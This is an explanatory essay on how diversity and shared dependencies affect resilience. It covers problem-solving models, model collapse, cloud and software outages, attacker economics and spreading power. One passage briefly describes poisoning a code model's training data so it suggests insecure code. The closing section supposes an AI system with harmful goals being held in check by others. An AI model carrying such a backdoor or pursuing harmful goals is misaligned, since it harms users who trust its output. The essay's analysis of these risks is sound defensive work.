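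Most of these doctors sensibly believed a large study and dropped the theory it contradicted. But if everyone does that, nobody is left to discover that the study was wrong. Societies need varied ideas because they can't know in advance which ones will work, and often only the people who pursue an unpopular idea can find the evidence for it.

### Hong and Page on diversity and ability

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known mathematical argument for varied thinking in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 solutions lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three step lengths, each from 1 to 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the solution 1 place ahead, then 4, then 11. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one.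 In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, so the group stops only at a solution that no member can improve on.

Hong and Page compared a group of the solvers that scored best individually with a group of solvers picked at random. The table shows the average value each group reached.

| Groups | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
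| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places. Picking solvers at random also lowered their average ability only slightly. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page added a theorem that a random group of problem solvers almost certainly beats a group of the best individual solvers, if the groups are large enough and the pool of solvers they are drawn from is larger still. They assume that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that any solution except the best can be improved by some solver, and that one solver is better than all the others.

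In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem follows almost entirely from these assumptions. They imply that all the solvers together always find the best solution, while any one of them sometimes fails. The proof also allows unlimited copies of each solver. With six different solvers, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, but the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the best solver, which together do no better than one copy. Employers can't hire multiple copies of the same applicant, so the theorem gives no guidance on whom to hire.

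The simulation doesn't use clones, so Thompson criticised it separately. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which Thompson took as evidence that randomness, not diversity, explained the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* replies that this argument depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's score compares two lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that solvers get stuck in different places.

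Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation, and the random group won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. But the best solvers on one problem were lucky rather than expert. They did no better than others on the next problem, because each solution's value was random and unrelated to its neighbours'. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. The case for diversity is therefore strongest on problems where past success is a poor guide to future success.

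In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz built a simpler model in which ability and diversity both help. Suppose there are 20 skills and each member of a two-person team has two of them. The table compares a more able team with a more varied one.

| Team | Chance of solving a problem that one random skill suits | Chance of solving a problem that all 20 skills suit |
|---|---|---|
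| Both have the same two skills, each of which works 70% of the time | 9.1% | 99.2% |
| They have four different skills, each of which works 50% of the time | 10% | 93.8% |

Diversity is even more valuable in defence, where one gap can be enough for an attacker. Suppose two guards each cover two of four kinds of attack, and each has a 70 percent chance of stopping an attack it covers. If an attacker tries two kinds at random, the guards stop both attacks about 14 percent of the time when they cover the same two kinds, and 49 percent of the time when they split the four kinds between them.

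### When scientists agree too soon

Hong and Page's solvers can always see whether a new solution is better, but scientists often can't. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that scientists who share all their results, like employers who share an algorithm, can abandon the better option after some early bad luck.

Four researchers are 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. The two who favour it test it, and the other two keep working on the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one. The new treatment really is better, but each test still has a 40 percent chance of a discouraging result, compared with 60 percent if the treatment were worse. Each researcher updates by Bayes's rule:

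New odds = old odds × P(result if better) / P(result if worse)

Both tests give discouraging results 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Each such result multiplies the odds by two thirds (0.4/0.6). The most confident researcher's odds fall from 1.94 (0.66/0.34) to 0.86, a confidence of 46 percent. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again. If that researcher had seen only one of the results, their confidence would have been about 56 percent, and they would have run another test.

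In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit is limited to hard problems. Zollman had compared treatments that work 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. When the difference, the group or each batch of data was larger, limiting communication only slowed learning. This weakens the case for limiting it, since larger experiments can prevent the same mistake without the delay.

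In general, disagreement helps if it lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists' approaches varied can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. If doctors had stayed divided about ulcers after Warren and Marshall's discovery, patients would have gone on suffering needlessly.

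*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes some evidence of this problem from an analysis of published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on many of the papers behind a claim, they tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature, and later experiments were less likely to confirm the claim. Many papers that agree can therefore provide only a few independent tests of a claim.

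### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

AI could reduce the variety of ideas over time if people and models both learn from what models write. Two kinds of collapse could follow, one in the models and one in what people know.

Model collapse happens when AI models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare material disappears first. For example, an archive might hold 100 recipes, two of them for rye bread. If a model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new recipes at random, the chance that none is for rye bread is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If none is, a later model that learns only from the new archive can't bring rye bread back. Over enough generations, chance removes every kind of recipe but one.

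Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the previous one. By the fifth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random tenth of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Such collapse is therefore a danger mainly for developers who can't get, or don't keep, enough human writing.

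Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of what people know and use. Andrew Peterson, who introduced the term, modelled people who choose between AI, which gives them mostly typical views, and a more expensive search through the full range of views. When AI made information 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount. Knowledge can collapse this way even if no model trains on AI text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that it can also happen when people do all the writing. For example, if film critics ask ChatGPT which films to consider for a list of the best ever, they may all discuss the same films, and software that detects AI-written text would not flag their lists if they wrote every word themselves.

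Copying becomes less useful when too many people do it. In a puzzle known as Rogers' paradox, some people learn about a changing world for themselves, and others copy them, which takes less effort. Copying spreads until so much of the copied information is out of date that copiers do no better than learners. On average, people are then no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports simulations by Collins and colleagues in which adding an AI that learns from the population didn't remove the paradox. The paradox disappeared when people who found that a copied answer failed worked out the answer for themselves.

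So the size of the danger depends on how much people stop finding things out for themselves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a review of an economic model of knowledge collapse, notes that the model's main result depends on this quantity, which its creators did not measure. The review also questions the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption that recent mathematics contradicts.

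### An experiment with several AI models

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, tests whether having several models slows model collapse. Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and trained a copy of the same small language model on each part. Each model then generated new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times, measuring how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that was not in their training data.

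To measure diversity, they used an index from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ w ln w)

Here w is each model's share of the whole. Four models with equal shares have a D of 4. If one had 70 percent and the other three had 10 percent each, D would be about 2.6. All the models in the experiment had equal shares, so D was just the number of models and didn't measure how different they were from each other.

More diversity did not always help. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it learned from all the data. It then deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average. The best number of models rose with more rounds. When the models were nearly three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was 16, the highest tested. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with human text in each round made the differences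 smaller but hardly changed the best number.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns most from text whose content it hasn't already learned, so models with different training can learn more from one another's text than from their own. Commercial models train on largely overlapping data, so four companies' models may be much less diverse than the four in the experiment. The experiment also measured how well models predict Wikipedia, not how many good ideas a society has.

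### Whether AI narrows science

The largest study of AI's effect on research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), in which Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics, and the papers that built on it engaged with one another 22 percent less.

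The proposed explanation is that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. This is plausible, but scientists who choose AI may have favoured such questions anyway. Much of the study period also predates language models, when AI in science mostly meant tools for analysing data. A narrower range in research that uses AI does not necessarily mean that science as a whole covers less. If AI frees time for projects that nobody could take on before, the total range could grow even while most AI users crowd into popular areas.

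AI can also produce ideas that people had not thought of. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. This is a strong counterexample to the view that AI can only recombine the most common human ideas.

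Such ideas may do unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof no matter how strange it looks. Testing a strange theory about ulcers takes years of trials, and somebody has to believe in it enough to run them. If scientists used similar AI systems to decide which theories deserved a trial, they could all reject the same good idea, even if AI had proposed it.

### Hanson on fewer and larger cultures

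In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that cultures, like species, improve partly through selection. A few centuries ago the world had many thousands of small, fairly separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those with harmful customs. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few large cultures, and peace and wealth keep nearly all of those going. Customs now change quickly, but little removes the changes that turn out badly. Hanson's main example is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to maintain the population.

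But customs can improve without a culture dying, because people can see what works elsewhere and copy it, which is easier in a connected world. Large populations also have more inventors and are less likely to forget what they know. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost bone tools and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because too few people remained to pass on difficult skills, though other researchers dispute this.

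Hanson accepts that competition within a culture works well for technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can vary on their own. It works less well for values that nearly everyone shares, such as what earns respect, because nobody nearby lives differently enough to provide a comparison. That distinction is convincing, but it doesn't show that the old selection between cultures was better, since that favoured cultures that survived and conquered, whether or not their members lived well, and worked through enormous suffering. The argument gives a reason to keep some communities that live differently, particularly if values could become locked in, but not a reason to break up large cultures.

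### Personalised AI and shared facts

Some people fear that AI tailored to each user will produce the opposite of uniformity and leave people without shared facts. A personal assistant could choose what news its user sees, explain events in terms the user already accepts, and agree with the user's complaints about other people. Two neighbours might then disagree about what had happened as well as what to do.

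Such disagreement can be dangerous when protection depends on many people doing the same thing. Suppose each person with a disease infects four others on average when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks only if more than three quarters of people are immune, so that each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. If a third of the population refuses a fully effective vaccine because they believe it is a fraud, the disease can keep spreading even if everyone else is vaccinated.

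Differences can also damage trust. Hong and Page warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less mutual respect, effects their simulation left out. Thompson remarked that one could just as well call their diversity score a hostility score, since it only counts how often two solvers differ.

Personalized conversations with AI can also bring people closer to the same facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and a company that profits from keeping users happy may prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

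A society can have variety without isolating individuals. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that networks solved problems best when people with different abilities were mixed and people with similar knowledge were grouped together. The groups then kept their knowledge distinct for longer, which gave the whole network more to combine. A country's medical schools could work like this if each had its own research tradition and published results that the others could check. A million people who each trusted only their own AI assistant could not combine their knowledge in this way.

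Whether a difference helps or hinders collective security depends on what people differ about and on whether they have to act together.

| What people differ about | When difference helps | When it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Theories and methods | The evidence is weak, so it is worth testing several possibilities | The evidence is strong, but some people still act on the refuted theory |
| Sources of information | One source is wrong, and others reveal the mistake | People dismiss every source but their own |
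| Ways of life | A new custom turns out badly, and other communities still have an alternative | Communities stop trading or cooperating with one another |
| Rules for acting together, such as what an alarm means or how to count votes | Separate places try different rules and compare the results | People in one place follow different rules at the same time |

AI can personalise some parts of a message and leave others unchanged. A flood warning can reach one resident in Spanish, another as a recording and a third with directions for wheelchair users, as long as all three learn that the river will overflow at six o'clock.

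## Shared suppliers and shared software

A flood warning sent in three forms reaches nobody if all three depend on one data centre and it loses power. Shared dependencies like this are easy to miss in AI services, because each service has several layers and customers usually deal only with the top one. Chips do the calculations, and data centres house, power and cool them. Cloud companies rent out the computers, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on them, and other companies build applications on the models.

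Suppose an insurance company wants to keep sorting claims even if a supplier fails, so it signs contracts with three AI vendors. The table shows what each vendor can't work without.

| Layer | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | B | B |
| Cloud company | X | X | Y |
| Network service that carries customers' requests | N | N | N |

Vendor 1 still works if model B fails, and vendor 3 still works if cloud company X fails. But if network service N fails, all three vendors stop. N is a single point of failure, as is anything else that appears on every vendor's list. Even if they used three different network services, the company would lose all three vendors if X and B failed on the same day.

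If all three vendors buy from one chip maker and it stops delivering, the effects come more slowly, because the chips they already have keep working. The vendors would struggle to grow or replace broken machines, but the insurance company could still sort its claims the next morning.

Something close to the failure of N happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that stores copies of websites near their users and serves about 20 percent of the world's sites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that Cloudflare's systems failed for about five and a half hours. The failure disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, Anthropic's rival model, so a person who kept one as a backup for the other may have lost both. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom Willison (2025) quotes, gave a cause unrelated to AI models: a change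 to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file went out to every machine in the network, and the software that read it failed because the file was over its size limit.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen studied such dependencies in *The AI resilience challenge*, published in November 2026. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report distinguishes concentration, where many organisations rely on the same supplier, from correlation, where separate systems make similar mistakes because they share data, design or decision logic. Counting suppliers can reveal some concentration but little correlation. If two banks use unrelated products that both underestimate the same kind of loan risk, neither has an outage, and the problem may first appear as a wave of complaints or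 lawsuits.

The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report identifies possible weaknesses but does not measure how often AI systems fail together or what such failures cost. Insurers know a lot about correlated losses, but they also sell protection against them, so the interviews are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

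### Why a few suppliers dominate

Advanced models are expensive to train but cheap to use. If training costs F, each user costs c to serve and there are N users, then

Average cost per user = F/N + c

If a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 per user to serve, a developer with 10 million users has an average cost of $105 per user, and one with 200 million users has an average cost of $10. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. It also collects more user data, which can help it improve the model and attract more users.

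These costs have risen quickly. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4 million, while training Google's Gemini Ultra three years later cost an estimated $191 million. Few companies can pay such sums, and large companies often buy the small ones that do well, so public money for new firms may not lead to lasting competition.

The cloud layer is concentrated too, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about two thirds of the world market in 2024. Most model developers need a lot of computing power, so a market can gain new models without gaining new places to run them. Many of the firms in the PYMNTS survey used more than one developer. A second contract protects them if the first developer fails, but not necessarily if the failure is at a cloud company that both developers use.

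Market share is also a poor guide to the damage a supplier's failure would do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), this was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but the effects were broad because many of the companies that used CrowdStrike ran critical services. TechTarget reports that the failure halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

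### How two large outages happened

CrowdStrike's program looks for signs of an attack by comparing a computer's activity with a set of rules, which the company updates often. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. This did no harm for months, because every rule of the new type accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing 21st value, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

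CrowdStrike's several layers of checks had gaps in the same place. The program that validated new rules assumed that 21 values would arrive. The rules used in the automated tests and the first rules sent to customers all accepted anything in the 21st field. The early releases succeeded, which made the new type of rule look safe, but they never tested the part that was broken.

The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Recovery took much longer because withdrawing the update did not restart computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose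 when to receive them.

Backups helped cause the cloud failure of October 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a database called DynamoDB, which many of its other services need. Programs find the database through an address record that must change as machines are added and removed. For safety, AWS had three independent updaters in separate locations, each able to install the latest plan for the record.

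AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them collided:

1. One updater checked that its plan was newer than the installed one, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second updater installed a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first updater, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second updater deleted that old plan, which left the address record empty.

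The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the three updaters could repair. Perrow described this kind of unforeseen interaction between safety components. Three identical updaters protected AWS against the loss of one location, but not against a flaw in how they worked together.

Engineers restored the address record in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all, but the attempts timed out before they finished, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and customers could not reliably start new virtual computers until the following afternoon. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

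The failure was in northern Virginia, but AWS customers in every region temporarily lost one way of logging in to a data service because it relied on a login system in Virginia. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use them, though updates to those copies were delayed. A second location can help a great deal, as long as it doesn't depend on the first.

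Amazon's online shop had failures in March 2026. Amazon disputes the claim that changes its engineers made with AI assistance contributed to them. AI could increase the number of outages even if the code it writes is as good as a person's. If one change in 10,000 causes a serious failure, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month will have about one serious failure every ten months. If AI lets it make 10,000 changes a month, it will have about one every month, unless AI or better testing also makes each change safer.

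### Why attackers prefer shared software

Attackers, unlike people who run into a flaw by accident, can choose which software to search for flaws, and they gain most from software with many users. Suppose finding a usable flaw costs $1 million and 10,000 firms run the same program. If an attacker can steal $500 from each firm, the flaw brings in $5 million. If the firms were divided equally among ten different programs, a flaw in one would bring in only $500,000, which is less than it cost to find.

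Variety can therefore deter attacks as well as limit their reach, but it deters them only while finding flaws is expensive. If AI cut the cost of finding a flaw to $50,000, an attacker could profit from attacking each of the ten programs. Small programs that had been safe because nobody bothered to attack them would become vulnerable first, and they often have the fewest people to repair them.

Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued against software monoculture in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Microsoft's Windows then ran on more than nine in ten desktop computers, so malicious software that exploited one flaw could spread to most of the world's machines. Geer and his colleagues argued that Microsoft worsened the problem by tightly integrating its products, which made the software more complex and harder for customers to leave. They wanted governments to limit critical industries'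 dependence on any one operating system and to require common standards so that different systems could work together.

The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that variety helps against some attacks but not others, and they distinguished three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of having many different systems |
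|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Bad settings, such as a password that nobody changed | Often harmful, since staff have more systems to set up correctly |
| Technology attack | A programming error | Helpful, if the systems have different errors |
| Trust attack | A person or machine that others wrongly trust | Little help |

Bad settings are usually the easiest weakness to exploit. Birman and Schneider therefore recommended a single well-managed system, with artificial variety to protect it against attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. For example, an operating system can place a program's data at different memory addresses on each computer. An attack that needs the data at a particular address then works on few machines and only crashes the program on others.

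This gives some of the benefit of variety with almost no burden on the user, but it changes only details that the program doesn't depend on. If a program fails to check whether a user may open a file, every copy has the same flaw, whatever its memory layout. Geer and colleagues' argument is strongest for such errors of logic, while Birman and Schneider's is strongest for organisations that can barely manage their existing systems.

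AI models add another shared target, their training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites experiments in which a few malicious files in the training data led a code-writing model to suggest insecure code, and another study that found tampering with large collections of web text practical at modest cost. A successful attack might affect several companies' models at once, because developers train on much of the same public material. Varying the memory addresses would not help, since the models would have learned the same flaw.

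### Faster discovery and faster repair

The same AI that helps attackers find flaws in software can help the software's owners remove them. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems worked on open-source software without human help. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired most of those they found. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

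Shared software makes this kind of defence more valuable, because one repair can protect every firm that uses the program. This is part of the appeal of Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and instead gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. A head start for the makers of a few widely used programs can protect far more people than those organisations employ, though it does less for people who rely on an obscure program whose makers were not selected.

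In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence about the model. It concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Once a company publishes a repair for its software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, which endangers firms that haven't yet installed the repair. Suppose 10 percent of firms install it within a day and 90 percent within two weeks. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack, a tenth of firms are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI lets them build it in a day, nine tenths are. A model that is good at exploiting known flaws can therefore do harm even if it never finds a new one.

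Installing every update at once would close that gap, but it would also make failures like CrowdStrike's more likely. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to a random 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and had stopped when they failed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when updates are staged this way, the other 99 percent of machines wait longer for protection. A short delay is usually worthwhile for a routine update, but may not be when attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes.

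Defenders have the clearest advantage with new software, because they can search it for flaws before anybody else sees it. If AI becomes good enough to find nearly all serious flaws before release, attackers will have few left to find. Older equipment is harder to protect. A hospital scanner may run software whose maker has closed, or the hospital may be unable to install a fix without repeating the scanner's safety tests. Writing fixes faster helps such machines only if somebody can deliver and install them.

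### One model that writes, tests and defends the same code

Many companies now use AI to write a program, review it for security and then attack it as a test. If one model does all three jobs, its blind spots as a programmer may also be its blind spots as a reviewer. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

Coincident-failure ratio = share of its own flaws that the model misses / share of independently planted flaws that it misses

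Suppose a model introduces a serious flaw in 10 percent of tasks and, as a reviewer, misses 20 percent of the flaws that others plant. If its mistakes in the two jobs were independent, an undetected flaw would remain in 2 percent of tasks. If it instead misses 60 percent of its own flaws, an undetected flaw remains in 6 percent of tasks, and the ratio of its miss rate on its own flaws to its miss rate on planted flaws is 3. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model was better at catching its own flaws than planted ones.

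Nobody has yet measured whether errors coincide across all three jobs, and Ghanem treats the claim that they do as a hypothesis, but indirect evidence supports it. In a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine older models, at least 62 percent had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Programs written by Ron and colleagues' coding agents also shared a mistake across companies and programming languages.

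Standards for checking critical software usually require the checkers to be independent of the programmers in their technical methods, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all these conditions and still license the same AI model. Even different models may have learned from the same public code, so hiring a second vendor removes only part of the overlap.

Tools that work differently can remove more of it. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, so it doesn't need to recognise the code as insecure. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error. But both compare the program with a statement of what it should do, and if that statement is wrong, a program can be proved to meet it and still do the wrong thing. The check on CrowdStrike's new rules failed in a similar way, because it compared them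 with a definition that did not match the program.

A human reviewer can question the statement itself, but only if they judge it independently of the model. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. A company can preserve some independence with little extra work by having reviewers record their own opinion first.

### Open-weight models as a second source

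A company that relies on a closed model can lose it through an outage, a price rise, a change of policy or the developer's bankruptcy. A copy of an open-weight model on the company's own machines protects against all of these. It also lets the company decide when to change versions, so a bad update can't reach every user on the same day.

Using an open-weight model as a backup now means only a small loss in quality. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for a backup that has to sort claims or answer routine questions for a few days. It may matter more for finding flaws in software, where an attacker with the better model could have an advantage.

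Many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a congressional report whose examples include Airbnb and DoorDash. These companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. But the best open-weight models come from one country, so relying on them replaces one form of concentration with another. Raschka put the best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models.

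This concentration differs from dependence on a cloud company because nobody in China can switch off a copy of a model in Chicago. The greater danger is losing access to future versions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights and nobody replaced them, a backup that was three months behind would be about fifteen months behind a year later. American law could also end the supply. The congressional report recommended excluding Chinese models from federal contract work, which would force every affected contractor to replace its models at the same time. A flaw or hidden behaviour in a popular model could also cause failures for many of its users.

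An open-weight model does not remove the dependence on lower layers either. A company running its own copy of Kimi on computers rented from AWS would still have been exposed to the failure in Virginia. To avoid that, it would need its own machines or a second cloud company, and expensive chips would sit idle on most days. Some open-weight models are also trained on the answers of closed ones, a method called distillation, and may inherit their mistakes. Open-weight models are a good second source of supply, but each pair of models has to be tested to see whether one is a useful check on the other.

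### Remedies and their costs

Companies can't remove a shared dependency that they don't know about. Zurich recommends that they map their use of AI beyond their direct suppliers. In the opening example, that would mean asking each of the three vendors which model, cloud company and network service it uses. This costs much less than running a second system, but vendors may refuse to answer or may change suppliers soon afterwards. A contract can require them to report such changes.

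Using several vendors costs a company more than using one, because staff have to connect and check each vendor and the company loses discounts for large orders. More outsiders also hold its data. A backup vendor may lack capacity when it is needed. Suppose one developer handles 60 percent of all AI requests and its competitors share the other 40 percent. If that developer fails and all its customers switch at once, the competitors must handle two and a half times their usual traffic. Some customers will get no service even though they have a second contract. A company can pay for reserved capacity, but the cheapest backup plans depend on other customers not having the same plan.

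Shared technical standards make work more portable between suppliers by letting a program send the same request to different models, but the models may respond differently. An instruction that makes one model return a neat list of claims may make another add comments that the next program can't read. To be ready to switch, a company needs test cases that it runs on the backup model whenever either model changes. It may also have to give up useful features that only one supplier offers. The University of St. Gallen warns in its announcement of the report *AI Resilience* (2026) that failures could spread through whole industries, and Zurich advises companies to practise switching before that happens.

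Insurers can encourage such preparation by charging less to firms that have tested their backups. But insurers protect themselves by covering many clients whose losses are unrelated. If a thousand clients each have a separate 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million, claims come to about $10 million in most years. If they all depend on one supplier that has a 1 percent chance a year of failing, there are no claims in most years and $1 billion in a year when it fails. Cueto reports that Zurich regards rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as possible warnings that a risk is becoming unmanageable. Governments may need to share the largest losses with insurers, through schemes like those that already exist for terrorism and natural disasters.

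Customers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, which is an argument for placing some duties on suppliers. Banking rules offer a model. International standards require about thirty of the world's largest banks to hold extra capital, between 1 and 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, depending on features such as a bank's size, its links to other institutions and how hard it would be to replace. An AI supplier's duties would have to be different, because capital would not restart a data centre.

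| Duty of a large bank | Possible duty of a large AI or cloud supplier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold extra capital | Keep spare computing capacity in a separate region | Expensive chips that are often idle |
| Pass stress tests | Switch off a region or model in a drill and show that critical customers can carry on | Some disruption, and the risk that the drill itself goes wrong |
| Plan for an orderly closure | Arrange for another operator to run the model if the company fails | One more copy of the model that somebody could steal |
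| Report its exposures to supervisors | Report outages, major customers and shared suppliers | Paperwork, and a sensitive list of targets to protect |

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical to financial firms. Similar rules could cover suppliers to hospitals, power companies and emergency services.

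Duties that grow with a supplier's importance would spare small companies costs that only a large one could afford, and so avoid strengthening the dominant firms. But regulators would have to measure importance by the services that would stop if the supplier failed, since CrowdStrike would have looked minor by its share of Windows computers. They would also have to check which suppliers each company relies on. If customers left a heavily regulated developer for five small ones that all rented computers from the same cloud company in Virginia, the market would look more diverse, but the customers would be no safer from another failure there.

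## One centre of power or many

An authority strong enough to impose duties on the largest AI companies could also abuse its power. Constitutions usually guard against this by dividing power. Suppose a president wants to jail a critic on a false charge. The police must make an arrest, a prosecutor must bring the case and a court must convict. If each would wrongly cooperate 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If the president has filled all three offices with loyal friends, the plan succeeds nearly every time, even though the constitution hasn't changed.

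Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, a looser arrangement in which many authorities decide independently but overlap and learn from one another. In the 1970s many reformers wanted American cities to merge their small police forces. Ostrom and colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis and found that small forces generally patrolled at least as well as the large city force. Larger organisations were better at running crime laboratories, so the best size depended on the task.

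Ostrom also found that people who shared a fishery or an irrigation system often prevented overuse without help from a central government. They could usually watch one another and punish anyone who broke the rules. Countries would find both much harder if they developed AI in secret.

### Dividing power and copying it

Some writers on catastrophic risk make a more general argument for dispersal:

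1. The worst catastrophes come mainly from individuals or small groups with enormous destructive power.
2. If a society spreads power widely, no individual or small group has that much of it.
3. So spreading power makes the worst catastrophes less likely.

On this view, even an AI system with harmful goals is not a disaster if it is weak and many others can stop it.

The claim about small groups fits nuclear weapons, which a few leaders control, and dictatorship. It fits climate change badly, because billions of people each contribute a little to it.

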